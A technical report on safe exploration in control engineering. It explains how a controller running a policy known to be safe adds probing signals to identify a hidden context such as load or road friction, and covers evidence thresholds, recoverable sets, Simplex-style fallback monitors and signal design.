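# Safe exploration with a known safe policy: exciting a control system to identify its context

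## Probing an unknown system under a policy known to be safe

Safe exploration with a known safe policy is a way of controlling a machine whose behaviour depends on a condition that its controller cannot measure. The controller starts with a rule that keeps the machine safe whatever the condition is. It adds small deliberate variations to its commands, infers the condition from the machine's response, and only then switches to a rule that suits the condition better. The idea belongs to control engineering and to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

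Take a robot that has to balance a pole. A motor swings a horizontal arm, the pole stands on the end of the arm, and the robot keeps the pole upright by moving the arm underneath it. Before each run somebody fixes a weight to the top of the pole, or leaves the pole bare, and the robot has no scale to weigh it with. Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, worked with exactly this machine, a Furuta pendulum, and their notation will do for the general case:

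x(k+1) = z(x(k), u(k), c)

Here k counts time steps. The state x(k) describes the machine at step k. For the pendulum, it consists of the angles and angular velocities of the arm and the pole. The input u(k) is the command to the motor. The function z, called the dynamics, gives the next state. Its last argument, c, is the context, a hidden condition that changes how the system responds and stays fixed during an experiment. For the pendulum, c has three possible values, one for each of two weights and one for no weight. For a car, c might be the friction of the road, which can take any value in a range.

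A policy is the rule that turns states into inputs. A simple policy for the pendulum multiplies each of the four state numbers by a fixed gain and adds the results. A safety constraint is a limit that no run may break, which here means that the pole must not fall. The same gains can satisfy the constraint with a bare pole and violate it with a loaded one, so the context matters for safety as well as performance. In Baumann and Schön's simulations, a learning algorithm failed 55 times in 1,000 iterations when it ignored the context and had no failures when it identified the context.

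### Why ordinary operation may hide the context

System identification means building a mathematical model of a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. The robot often can't work out c just by recording what happens while it does its job, because a controller that works well suppresses the variation needed to identify c.

The algebra is short. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, give the example of a system with a single state variable, x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k), where w is random noise and both a and b are unknown. Under a fixed feedback rule u = Kx, the next state is (a + bK)·x(k) plus noise. The recording therefore reveals the sum a + bK and nothing else about a or b. To see what this can cost, suppose that the system is in one of two contexts, with numbers chosen here for illustration:

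| | a | b | a + bK with K = −0.7 | a + bK with K = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Context B | 3.3 | 4 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

With K = −0.7, the state shrinks by half at every step in either context. The two contexts produce statistically identical data, so recording for longer would not distinguish them. But K = −1.2, the ideal gain for holding the state near zero in context A, makes the state in context B flip sign and grow by half at every step.

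Vignola and colleagues call changes in a and b that leave the recorded data unchanged "invisible" directions. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, shows that these are the directions in which the data carry zero Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply the distribution of the data depends on a parameter. Liu also finds that these directions do no harm if all the systems that look alike under the best feedback share that best feedback, since there is then no need to tell them apart. This is true of the one-variable system when the cost function doesn't penalize the input. The best gain is then −a/b, and the models that look alike under it have the same ratio a/b, so they need the same gain. This no longer holds when the cost function penalizes the input (for nonzero a and b). The result also concerns only a controller that already applies the best gain. A cautious starting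 policy usually doesn't, and contexts A and B in the table look alike under it but need different gains.

The same effect appears in real plants, though it is less clear-cut. *A novel corrective-source term approach to modeling unknown physics in aluminum extraction* (2022) models an electrolysis process whose feedback controller keeps operation safe and steady. Data from such a process vary too little for effective identification, so the researchers added random perturbations to the control inputs. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where data recorded under the original controllers were poorly suited to fitting a model accurate at the frequencies that mattered for the next controller.

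These recordings lacked excitation, the degree to which inputs and states vary enough for an engineer to estimate the unknown quantities. For example, the force a tyre can transmit rises with slip (the mismatch between the speed of the tread and the speed of the car), reaches a peak, and then falls as the tyre starts to slide. *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) fitted a tyre model to simulated data that stopped at different levels of slip. With data up to 2% slip, the fitted curve greatly overshot the true peak, which is dangerous because the model then overstates the available grip. Data up to 8% captured the peak but left the curve wrong for a fully sliding tyre, and only data up to 75% captured the whole curve. These figures are specific to this model and fitting method, since other methods estimate the peak from low slip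 alone. Still, the friction estimators that *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) compared all rely on high slip. The paper therefore used simulated aggressive driving, and it predicts worse results from natural driving, which seldom takes a tyre to its peak force.

### The circular difficulty, and a way out of it

Choosing a controller suited to the context c requires data about c. The most informative data tend to come from vigorous manoeuvres, but whether these are safe also depends on c. For example, braking hard reveals how slippery a road is, but on ice it can cause a skid. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, treats this as a problem of ordering. The controller must gather evidence before taking an action that relies on it, but the safety margin that action would use up may also limit how much evidence the controller can gather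 beforehand.

One response is to use a robust controller, which always plans for the worst condition within fixed bounds and never learns the actual one. This is safe but, as *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out, conservative. The opposite response is to try actions at random, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do. This is harmless in a video game but can crash a real helicopter.

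A safe policy is a control rule known in advance to respect the safety constraints in every context still thought possible. Baumann and Schön assume that the designer can supply at least one, with a small stated probability of error. They concede that the assumption may seem strong, but their reason for it is hard to dispute. In the first experiment the robot has no data with which to estimate the context, so its actions must be acceptable in every possible context. The policy can perform arbitrarily badly, which makes the assumption easier to accept. For a mobile robot that must reach a target across an unknown surface without hitting obstacles, a policy that barely moves the robot would qualify.

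The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the safe policy. The system now stays within its limits in any of the contexts, though it may accomplish little.
2. Add a probing signal, a deliberate variation on top of the policy's input. Baumann and Schön used a chirp, an oscillation whose frequency sweeps over a range.
3. Compare the response with what each context would produce. The comparison can use equations for each context or, as on the pendulum, recordings from earlier runs. A response that matches no recording points to a context that the robot has not met before.
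4. Choose a policy suited to the context that the data support. If they support none clearly enough, stay with the safe policy.

In the table's example, the second step makes the effect of b visible. The input becomes u = −0.7x + η, where η is the probing signal. The next state is then 0.5·x(k) + b·η(k) + w(k), so the same value of η moves the state four times as far in context B as in context A. A run made to learn the context in this way is called an identification experiment.

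The safe policy can also serve as a fallback after probing. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues first applies a known stabilizing gain with random exploration noise, then switches to gains computed from its estimates. It returns permanently to the original gain if an estimated model fails its checks or the state grows too large. The algorithm assumes only that the original gain is stabilizing, which is weaker than safety in the sense used here. A stabilizing gain keeps the state from growing without bound in the long run, but it does not guarantee that the state stays within a particular limit while the noise is on. Even a policy that is safe by itself may become unsafe when a probe is added, so the designer has to show that the policy leaves enough margin for the probe.

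### How much evidence is enough

The third step needs a measure of how strongly the data favour one context over another. That measure is the evidence, and the two contexts in the table are enough to define it. Subtract the part of the next state that both contexts predict, and call the remainder y(k) = x(k+1) − 0.5·x(k). In context A, y should equal η plus noise, and in context B it should equal 4η plus noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation, the logarithm of its probability density under A divided by its density under B, is

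ℓ = [(y − 4η)² − (y − η)²] / (2σ²)

A positive value favours A and a negative value favours B. With σ = 1 and a nudge of η = 0.1, an observation of y = 0.3 gives ℓ = −0.015, which very slightly favours B. Adding up ℓ over successive steps gives a total L. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, and one nat in favour of A means the data are about 2.7 times as probable under A as under B. The policy's choices cancel out of the ratio because the same policy runs in both contexts.

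The expected value of the log-likelihood ratio, when A is the true context, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a Gaussian observation whose mean is θ·u, with θ equal to θ_A or θ_B according to the context, Saligrama gives it as

KL = (θ_A − θ_B)²·u² / (2σ²)

In the table's example, η corresponds to u and b to θ, so each step yields 4.5·η²/σ² nats on average. Without a probe, as in ordinary operation, the yield is zero. A probe one tenth the size of the noise yields 0.045 nats per step, and doubling the probe quadruples the yield.

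Suppose the designer will tolerate a probability δ of accepting A when B is true. The designer can then accept A once L reaches log(1/δ). If B is true, the likelihood ratio (the density of all the data under A divided by their density under B) starts at 1, and at every step its expected next value equals its current value. A positive quantity that behaves this way reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, however long the experiment lasts. For an error probability of one in a million, the threshold is 13.8 nats. When A is true, the small probe above takes about 307 steps on average to reach it, and the doubled probe takes about 77.

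No other rule can make errors this rare with much less information. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which Saligrama uses in a related bound, implies that the two error probabilities (choosing A when B is true, and failing to choose A when it is) sum to at least ½·e^(−D), where D is the KL divergence of the whole experiment. Keeping both errors below δ therefore requires D to be at least log(1/(4δ)), or 12.4 nats for one in a million. So an error probability of δ requires log(1/δ) nats, up to a constant factor. A test that fixes its length in advance and picks the likelier context at the end would need about 45 nats here to make both errors that rare.

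Because the duration depends on the logarithm of the error probability, reducing that probability from one in a million to one in a million million only doubles the time needed. Weakening the probe has a larger effect, since halving η quadruples the duration. All these figures assume that the two models and the noise level are correct, which is a strong assumption for a real machine.

### Origins

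The idea that a controller should act partly in order to learn goes back to Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960). *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarises it this way: a controller facing an uncertain process must both direct the state towards its goal and probe the process so that later control improves. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the two jobs as probing and caution. They trace adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs, to the 1950s and to autopilots for aircraft that met a wide range of flying conditions. Adaptive control considers only past observations, while dual control also takes account of future ones, according to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Neither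 field began with a safety guarantee. The MIT rule, an adaptive scheme from 1958, could make the system unstable, and Naveed and colleagues remark that dual control methods still do not generally consider safety constraints. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests using a safe policy for exploration, which it calls "trusted policy oversight". Given a trusted policy and a model of the environment, the learner tries only actions from which the trusted policy is expected to recover. The survey offers no algorithm, but gives the example of an aircraft that may dive towards the ground provided that it can pull out in time.

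## What the safe policy must guarantee

An aircraft can pull out of a dive only if it has enough height left, its elevators still respond and the pull-out starts soon enough. A safe policy depends on similar conditions, most of which concern what happens after the next command. A controller that fails any one of them can cause an accident.

### Safe actions, stable controllers and safe policies

Suppose a motor drives a trolley along a rail, and a wall stands 1.2 metres beyond the point where the trolley should stop. Let p be the trolley's position in metres past that point, and v the distance it moves per time step. The motor adds u to v at each step:

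p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)

The safety constraint is that p never exceeds 1.2. The trolley passes the stopping point with v = 1, and the table gives its position under two invented controllers.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle controller, u = −0.25p − 0.5v | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Firm controller, u = −0.25p − v | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

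Both controllers are stabilising, so on a rail without a wall, either would bring the trolley to rest at the stopping point. With the wall, the gentle controller crashes the trolley at the second step. Stability is not enough for safety because the constraint applies to every position along the way, not just the final one.

A still weaker requirement is that each action be safe, meaning that it keeps the next position within the limit. At p = 0 and v = 1, every action meets this requirement, because the trolley will be at 1 metre after one step whatever the motor does. But unless the motor brakes by at least 0.8 straight away, the trolley hits the wall one step later. A safe policy must therefore choose actions after which it can still keep the trolley within the limit at every later step.

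### Safety in every context

Baumann and Schön state the assumption of a safe policy formally for policies with adjustable parameters a, such as feedback gains. A constraint function g_i(a, c) is positive when a run with parameters a in context c respects the i-th limit. They assume that the designer has at least one parameter vector a for which

g_i(a, c) > 0 for all contexts c and all constraints i, with probability at least 1 − δ_safe.

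Suppose the trolley's motor may have lost half its strength, in which case v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.5u(k). The firm controller still stabilises the weakened trolley, but the trolley now travels 1.63 metres past the stopping point and hits the wall on the way. A designer who tested the controller only with a healthy motor would miss this failure and conclude that the controller was safe.

Their example of a safe policy, a robot that barely moves, works only where standing still is harmless. A balancing pole falls if the motor does nothing. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a corridor with an obstacle that fills the whole width and moves at twice the robot's top speed. A robot that stands still gets hit, so the safe policy has to drive it into a pocket in the side wall and wait there. Keeping a system safe may therefore take a good deal of skill,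 even when the policy isn't meant to do the task.

The designer also can't make up for a doubtful safe policy by identifying the context better later. In Baumann and Schön's theorem, the probability that an experiment is safe includes the factor 1 − δ_safe, however reliably the algorithm recognises the context.

Saligrama requires uniform safety, which applies to a whole controller instead of one set of gains. Let Θ₀ be the set of contexts thought possible at the start. A controller is uniformly safe over a period of T steps if

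P_θ(any violation within T steps) ≤ η_T for every context θ in Θ₀.

Setting η_T to zero gives hard safety, under which violations have probability zero. The controller may learn from data and behave differently in different contexts, but the designer must certify it before knowing the true context. The bound therefore covers all the controller's decisions, including the decision to leave the safe policy.

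The guarantee must hold for every context, so a low average risk over contexts isn't enough. If one road in a thousand is icy, a policy that always crashes on ice and never elsewhere has an average risk of 0.1%. It still isn't uniformly safe for any η_T below 1, because its crash probability on ice is 1.

The two definitions also cover different periods. Baumann and Schön's theorem bounds the risk of one experiment, while Saligrama's bound covers the whole period. The difference matters when a machine runs many experiments. If each has an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand is about 63%.

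The same requirement works for a continuous range of contexts, and even for dynamics that a short list of parameters can't describe. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) keep a set of all models that remain plausible given the data. They execute a plan only if it satisfies the constraints for every model in the set and every possible disturbance. As data accumulate, the set shrinks and more plans qualify.

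### Invariance and recovery

The designer needs a region where the safe policy can keep the system within its limits indefinitely, and a guarantee that the policy can return the system to that region. Keeping the limits for only the next ten seconds is of little use, because the system could end up in a state from which a violation is unavoidable.

Kim and colleagues give a definition with both parts. Let C be the set of permitted states, and let S₀ be a smaller set inside it, called the terminal set. For the robot in the corridor, S₀ includes the pocket. Write φ_t(x) for the state that the system reaches after time t if the policy takes over at state x. The recoverable set over a time T is then

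R(T) = {x in C : φ_t(x) is in C for all t from 0 to T, and φ_T(x) is in S₀}.

In words, these are the states from which the policy brings the system into the terminal set without a violation on the way. A policy is a backup policy for S₀, with recovery time T_B, if it meets two conditions:

1. The recoverable set R(T_B) contains a neighbourhood of S₀, meaning that it extends at least a little beyond S₀ on all sides.
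2. The set S₀ is forward invariant under the policy. Once the system is in S₀, the policy keeps it there.

Without the recovery condition, the designer would have no guarantee about what happens after a gust of wind or a probing signal pushes the system just outside S₀. The guarantee would end at time T_B if the policy did not also satisfy invariance. For example, an aircraft circling at a constant height is safe only until its fuel runs out, so circling is a backup policy only in a model that leaves out fuel.

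The recoverable set depends on the policy as well as on the machine. If S₀ is a small region around rest at the trolley's stopping point, the firm controller can recover a trolley passing through that point at speeds up to 1.2, while the gentle controller can do so only up to 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that, in general, a poor backup policy shrinks the recoverable region. An inaccurate model also shrinks the region, and it can make the computed region wrong. Allowing a longer recovery time enlarges the region.

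Prajapat and colleagues require only that the system be able to return to S₀ at every moment, not that it keep returning, so a car or drone can explore without interruption. A later section, on manoeuvres with a verified return, covers how an algorithm checks this while the machine is moving.

### Regions that depend on the context

When the dynamics depend on the context, so does the recoverable set. The firm controller can recover the trolley from any speed up to 1.2 at the stopping point with a full-strength motor, but only up to 0.73 with the half-strength motor. If the motor could be in either state, the speed there must stay at or below 0.73, because only those speeds are recoverable in both contexts. In general, the states that count as recoverable are the intersection of the recoverable sets R_c over all contexts c that are still possible.

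*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) builds on Simplex, a scheme for using an unverified controller. The paper says that engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the machine, while a simpler controller that engineers can verify stands by. A monitor continually selects which one runs the machine, switching to the verified controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover it.

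The monitor needs a description of this region. A natural starting point is the verified controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller eventually brings the machine to its target. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) removes the states that violate a safety constraint and also requires the remaining region to be invariant. Invariance is needed because a state can satisfy the constraint and still lead to a violation. For example, the trolley state p = 0, v = 1 lies in the gentle controller's region of attraction and satisfies the constraint, but a trolley that starts there under this controller hits the wall.

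Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compute such regions separately for each context. Their machine is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement. The context is the curvature of the path, which affects whether the verified controller can bring the robot back from a given position and heading. The method does most of the work in advance:

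1. Find a region around the path within which the verified controller pulls the robot towards the path at every curvature. This is the target region.
2. Divide the range of curvatures into narrow bins and the robot's possible states into cells.
3. For each bin and each cell, compute an outer bound on all the trajectories that start in the cell. Accept the cell if the bound stays within 1 metre of the path and ends up inside the target region. If it doesn't, split the cell and try the smaller pieces, down to a fixed depth.
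4. While the robot is driving, take the bins that are still possible and intersect their accepted regions.

Ruling out a bin never shrinks the intersection and can enlarge it, so identification can widen the range of states the system may safely enter. For example, once the data prove that a trolley's motor is at full strength, the trolley may pass the stopping point at 1.2 instead of 0.73 under the same safe policy.

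Jäger and colleagues also allow several verified controllers, called candidates, because each may recover the robot from states that another can't. Their monitor lets the high-performance controller continue if a single candidate can recover the robot at every curvature still possible. If one candidate could recover the robot only on left-hand bends and another only on right-hand bends, neither would be a safe choice while the direction of the bend was unknown.

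Learning the context is easier here than in the problem in this report's title, because the robot estimates the curvature from its planned path and doesn't have to probe. The rule about intersections is the same in both cases.

### Spare margin for the probing signal

If the trolley passes the stopping point at 1.2, the firm controller stops it exactly at the wall, so any probe that weakens the braking even slightly causes a collision.

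Furieri, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Design of Safe Output Feedback Controllers from Noisy Data*, deal with this by treating the probe as one more disturbance. Suppose the designer knows that disturbances at the input never exceed w_∞ in size, and wants to add a probe that never exceeds η_∞. The designer then looks for a controller that respects the limits under disturbances up to

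w_∞ + η_∞.

Any controller that passes this stricter test is safe with the probe switched on. The next section calculates how large η_∞ can be.

The margin need not be a distance that the system regains after each nudge. Saligrama gives the example of a device that heats up in use. A command u reduces the remaining thermal headroom d, which must not fall below zero:

d(t+1) = d(t) − θ·u(t)²

Here θ is the context, and it is larger for a worn device than for a healthy one. Sending no command is safe in either context, but each probe permanently uses up some headroom. If the headroom is 10 and θ = 0.1 for the worn device, the controller can send at most a hundred commands of size 1. In such a case, the designer has to limit the total amount of probing as well as the size of each command.

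### A context that stays fixed

On Baumann and Schön's pendulum, the weight stays the same throughout a run, and identification depends on this. If the weight fell off halfway, the recording would mix two contexts and might match neither. It might also match the earlier context, and the controller would then choose a policy for a pole that still had the weight attached. So the context has to stay fixed for as long as the controller relies on the result, which may be longer than the experiment.

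Jäger and colleagues require the set of possible curvatures to remain correct for the longest time a recovery can take. They also conclude that the intersection of the regions guarantees safe recovery even if the curvature moves from one bin to another on the way, but this doesn't follow in general. Take a system with two state variables, x and y, which must both stay between −3 and 3. At each step, the safe policy turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) in context A and into (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y) in context B. In either context alone, a system that starts at (0, 1) stays within the limits and settles at zero, so (0, 1) belongs to the intersection. But if the context changes from A to B after the first step, the system moves to (2, 0.5) and then to (1, 4.25), which is outside the limits.

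If the context changes from A to B after one step, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) and then to (1, 4.25), which is over the limit. The first step, in context A, took the system to a state recoverable only in A. If the context can change during recovery, the designer has to include the changes in the calculation, for example by checking every possible sequence of contexts. The intersection is enough when the context is unknown but fixed, which is the case that matters for an identification experiment.

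### Enough authority and a fast enough switch

The motors, brakes or control surfaces that the safe policy uses must be strong enough to carry out its commands. Control engineers call this actuator authority. The policy must also take over in time. The table shows how both requirements affect the trolley. It gives the highest speed the trolley can have at the stopping point and still be kept off the wall by the firm controller, assuming the motor applies no force until the controller takes over.

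| | Full-strength motor | Half-strength motor |
|---|---|---|
| Controller takes over at once | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Controller takes over one step late | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A delay of a single step costs more here than the loss of half the motor's strength.

Lost authority is hard to notice because a machine may seldom use the actuators that its safe policy needs. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a fault dormant if the recorded data have exactly the same probability distribution with the fault as without it, which happens when the current policy never uses the faulty part. For example, years of driving without using the emergency brake give no information about whether it still works.

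Nguyen and Huynh describe each actuator by its effectiveness, which is 1 for a healthy actuator, and assume a known lower bound g_min above zero. A safe policy needs such a bound, and a positive bound may still be too low. If the trolley's motor might retain only a tenth of its strength, the firm controller has to recover the trolley with that tenth. If the bound were zero, the motor might do nothing, and no controller could then stop a moving trolley. Nguyen and Huynh also assume that at most one actuator changes, so a designer who uses their method to check a safe policy makes the same assumption.

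Experiments by Jäger and colleagues show how much the timing of the handover matters on a real machine. Their monitor predicts the robot's state a short time ahead and hands over control if the robot could not recover from that state. Predicting further ahead makes it hand over earlier. They injected steering faults and varied the prediction time in multiples of the 0.05-second control period.

In simulations that used the same equations as the safety calculation, predicting one period ahead was enough, and the robot strayed at most 0.98 metres from the path in thousands of runs. On the physical robot, the same setting let it stray as far as 11.4 metres. Predicting ten periods ahead worked when the robot had one verified controller, but when it could switch between two, it exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Only predicting 15 periods ahead, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within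 the limit in every configuration, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres.

The paper attributes the difference to dynamics that its equations leave out, and it lists wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits as effects to include in future. The monitor's computing time is too short to explain the difference, since it averaged 0.03 milliseconds and never exceeded 4.2 milliseconds. The proof was therefore correct for a robot that responds instantly, but the actual robot doesn't. The 0.75 seconds was found by trial and error, so the physical robot's safety depends on an empirical margin added to the proof. I expect most real systems to need a similar margin.

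### Where safe policies come from

Robust design is the most systematic source of safe policies. The designer models the system, bounds every uncertainty in the model, and searches for a controller that respects the safety limits in every case within those bounds. Furieri and colleagues do this for linear systems, starting from a rough estimate of how the system responds to inputs and a bound on the estimate's error. They tighten the safety constraints enough to cover the worst combination of model error and disturbance. Any controller that satisfies the tightened constraints is safe on the real system if the bounds are right.

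Tightening the constraints to allow for estimation error worsens performance. In one of their examples, the estimate was off by at most 0.01, and the resulting controller had about four times the cost of the best controller for a perfectly known system. With larger errors, the constraints tighten further until no controller satisfies them. The designer is then left without a controller, although a safe one may still exist, because the tightened constraints are stricter than necessary.

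A robust design can fail if the true system lies outside the assumed bounds, for example if disturbances occasionally exceed their supposed maximum. The guarantee may also cover less time than the job takes. Furieri and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed number of steps from a given start, so it would need an invariant terminal set to hold indefinitely.

Many systems, like the electrolysis process described earlier, already have a controller with a long record of safe operation. This incumbent controller is attractive because it needs no model, but its record supports a claim only about the mix of contexts in which it has run. If a controller has had no violation in n independent runs, a standard statistical rule puts its risk per run below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs, this bound is about 0.1%. But if only 1% of those runs took place on ice, the record contains 30 icy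 runs, and the bound for ice is about 10%. Uniform safety depends on the bound for ice. The record also doesn't show how the controller behaves with a probing signal, unless somebody has tried one.

A human operator can take over from a learning controller, as a safety driver does in a test car. People often sense a change of context themselves, for instance when the steering wheel goes light on ice, but they react slowly. A driver who needs one second to react at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres before doing anything, so the recoverable set has to be smaller. It is also hard to state the operator's policy precisely enough to prove anything about it, since a tired driver and an alert one may respond differently to the same event.

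A backup controller helps less if it can fail together with the main one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a computing system remain exposed to correlated faults and to errors in their common design, which is a reason to use different algorithms or different sensors. If a learned controller and its backup both read the same camera, a dirty lens can make both fail, even if the backup is simple and well verified.

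### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

All of these sources require some prior knowledge before the first run. Furieri and colleagues state that guaranteeing safe exploration without prior information is "inherently impossible". If every available action is unsafe in some context that the designer can't exclude, no first action is guaranteed to be safe. A learning algorithm can't help because it has no data yet.

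Suppose a technician may have connected the trolley's motor the wrong way round, so that the command u changes the speed by +u in one context and by −u in the other. The trolley passes the stopping point with v = 1. To avoid the wall, u must be −0.8 or lower if the wiring is correct and 0.8 or higher if it is reversed. Each context therefore has a safe policy, but no policy is safe in both. If the trolley starts at rest, a command of zero is safe in either context because it keeps the trolley still. Knowing beforehand which way the motor turns, or being able to start from rest, would therefore be enough to guarantee a safe policy here.

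The methods require different prior knowledge. Baumann and Schön need a parameter vector already established to be safe, but no bounds on how strongly the context can disturb the system. Prajapat and colleagues assume bounds on the noise and on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be, as well as an invariant safe set to start in. Jäger and colleagues need equations for the robot and the full range of curvatures it may meet.

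In each method, the designer has to decide which contexts to allow for before the first run, using knowledge from other sources, such as physics, earlier machines or the maker's specifications. Allowing for more contexts makes it more likely that the true one is included, but it also shrinks the intersection of the recoverable sets, which makes a safe policy harder to find and eventually impossible.

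## Adding a probing signal to the safe policy

At each step of an identification experiment, the controller computes the safe policy's command and adds a small extra term:

u(k) = π_safe(x(k)) + η(k)

Here π_safe is the safe policy and η(k) is the probing signal. The feedback stays on, so if the probe pushes the state towards a limit, the policy pushes it back at the next step. A probe can therefore be safe on a balancing robot, which would fall over if the motor received the probe alone.

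Researchers in reinforcement learning added noise to working policies before they knew how much noise was safe. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, copied a baseline policy into a memory of states and actions, then added small amounts of Gaussian noise to the copied actions to find better ones. If the machine reached a state too far from any in the memory, the baseline policy took over. They proposed starting with almost no noise and raising it until the new policy was good enough or the damage became too high. They accepted that such exploration can't rule out accidents. A designer who can bound the disturbances and the differences between contexts can calculate how much noise is safe instead of finding it by trial and error.

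### Signals and what they reveal

The simplest probe is random noise, drawn afresh at every step. White noise contains all frequencies equally, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the contexts differ in their fast or their slow behaviour. But Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so no safety margin can cover every possible value. *Non-asymptotic System Identification for Linear Systems with Nonlinear Policies* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires a bounded probe, such as Gaussian noise with its extremes cut off.

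A pseudo-random binary signal switches between two values, such as +0.7 and −0.7, in a sequence that imitates white noise. Its magnitude is always at the permitted maximum, so no other signal with the same maximum has more power. But two levels can't show whether the machine's response to the input is curved, because a straight line fits any two points. *Yet another introduction to linear dynamical systems control* (2020) describes a single amplitude as sufficient, but it covers only linear systems.

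A chirp sweeps through a range of frequencies and shows how the machine's response changes with frequency. For example, it can reveal a resonance, a frequency at which the machine responds unusually strongly. A heavier load usually lowers that frequency. The sweep has to be slow enough to excite every frequency in the range. Because the chirp is the same in every run, it is easy to compare a new response with old recordings, as Baumann and Schön did on their pendulum.

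A multisine is a sum of sine waves whose frequencies are all multiples of 1/T:

η(t) = Σ_i A_i · sin(2π·k_i·t/T + φ_i)

The whole numbers k_i select the frequencies, the amplitudes A_i set the power at each one, and the phases φ_i shift the waves in time. The signal repeats every T seconds, so once the machine has settled, any difference between one period and the next comes from noise. Engineers can then estimate the noise from the same data, as *A nonlinear state-space approach to hysteresis identification* (2016) points out. An incorrect noise level would make the controller overstate or understate the evidence for a context.

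Changing the phases provides a second check for nonlinearity. In a linear system, the gain at each frequency doesn't depend on the phases. If an engineer repeats the experiment with new random phases and the estimated gains change by more than the noise explains, the system is nonlinear. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) recommends repeating the experiment this way to estimate the level of nonlinear distortion. *Identification of block-oriented nonlinear systems starting from linear approximations* (2016) describes seven sets of phases, with two periods of each, as a typical choice. The survey adds that engineers can add a small multisine to a more realistic input, much as they would add a probing signal to a safe policy.

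A safety limit restricts the largest value of the probe, while the evidence grows with the probe's power, the average of η². The designer therefore wants a low peak factor, which is the largest absolute value of the signal divided by its root mean square. A binary signal has a peak factor of 1, the lowest possible. A sine wave has 1.41 and uniform noise 1.73. A badly designed multisine can have a much higher peak factor, such as 4.5 when ten equal sine waves all peak at the same moment.

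Choosing better phases lowers the peak without reducing the power. *Comparison of Multisine Peak Factor Minimization Algorithms for Aircraft System Identification* (Matt, 2026) evaluates ways of doing this for NASA's flight tests.

1. Give the sine waves random phases and add them up.
2. Cut off the highest peaks of the sum.
3. Work out the amplitudes and phases of the clipped signal. Keep the new phases, but restore the intended amplitudes.
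4. Repeat from the second step, 1,000 times in all.

This ran about ten times faster than two alternatives. One optimised signal in the comparison has a peak factor of 1.44. At the same peak, it has almost ten times the power of a sum of ten sine waves that peak together, so evidence accumulates almost ten times as fast. In a flight test, the low peak lets engineers put more power into the aircraft without moving it far from the flight condition they want to model. They can also excite several control surfaces in one manoeuvre by giving each surface its own set of frequencies.

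A limit may apply to the machine's response as well as to the probe. Matt optimised a multisine of 40 frequencies together with its rate of change, which matters for actuators with limited speed. On a scale where a sine wave is 1, optimising the signal alone gave 0.98 for the signal and 1.47 for its rate of change, while optimising both gave 1.14 for each. A designer with a rough model of the response could do the same for a position or a temperature. The model would only guide the design, since the true response depends on the unknown context.

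### When the data are rich enough

Control engineers have formal conditions for enough excitation. Naveed and colleagues write the relation between data and unknowns as

Y(t) = F(t)·θ + noise

The vector θ contains the unknown parameters. Y(t) is the part of the machine's recent movement that the known dynamics don't explain, and F(t), the regressor, is a matrix computed from the recorded states and inputs. The regressor is persistently exciting if there are positive constants T and c for which

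∫ F(τ)ᵀF(τ) dτ ≥ c·I, integrated from t to t + T, for every starting time t.

The inequality means that every combination of parameters leaves a trace of at least a certain size in the data, in every window of length T. An adaptive controller that never stops adjusting itself needs excitation of this lasting kind. For a context that stays fixed, a weaker condition will do. A batch of M recorded pairs (Y_j, F_j) satisfies finite excitation if, for some positive constant λ_FE,

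λ_min(F_1ᵀF_1 + … + F_MᵀF_M) ≥ λ_FE

where λ_min denotes the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much the data contain about the combination of parameters that is hardest to see. Once it is large enough, the probing can stop.

The first section's example, x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k) with u = −0.7x, fails both conditions because the data can't reveal a change that raises a by 0.7 and b by 1. This change shifts the predicted next state by 0.7x + u, which is zero at every step. When a probe η is added to the input, the same change shifts the prediction by η, so the excitation in this direction is the sum of η² over the experiment.

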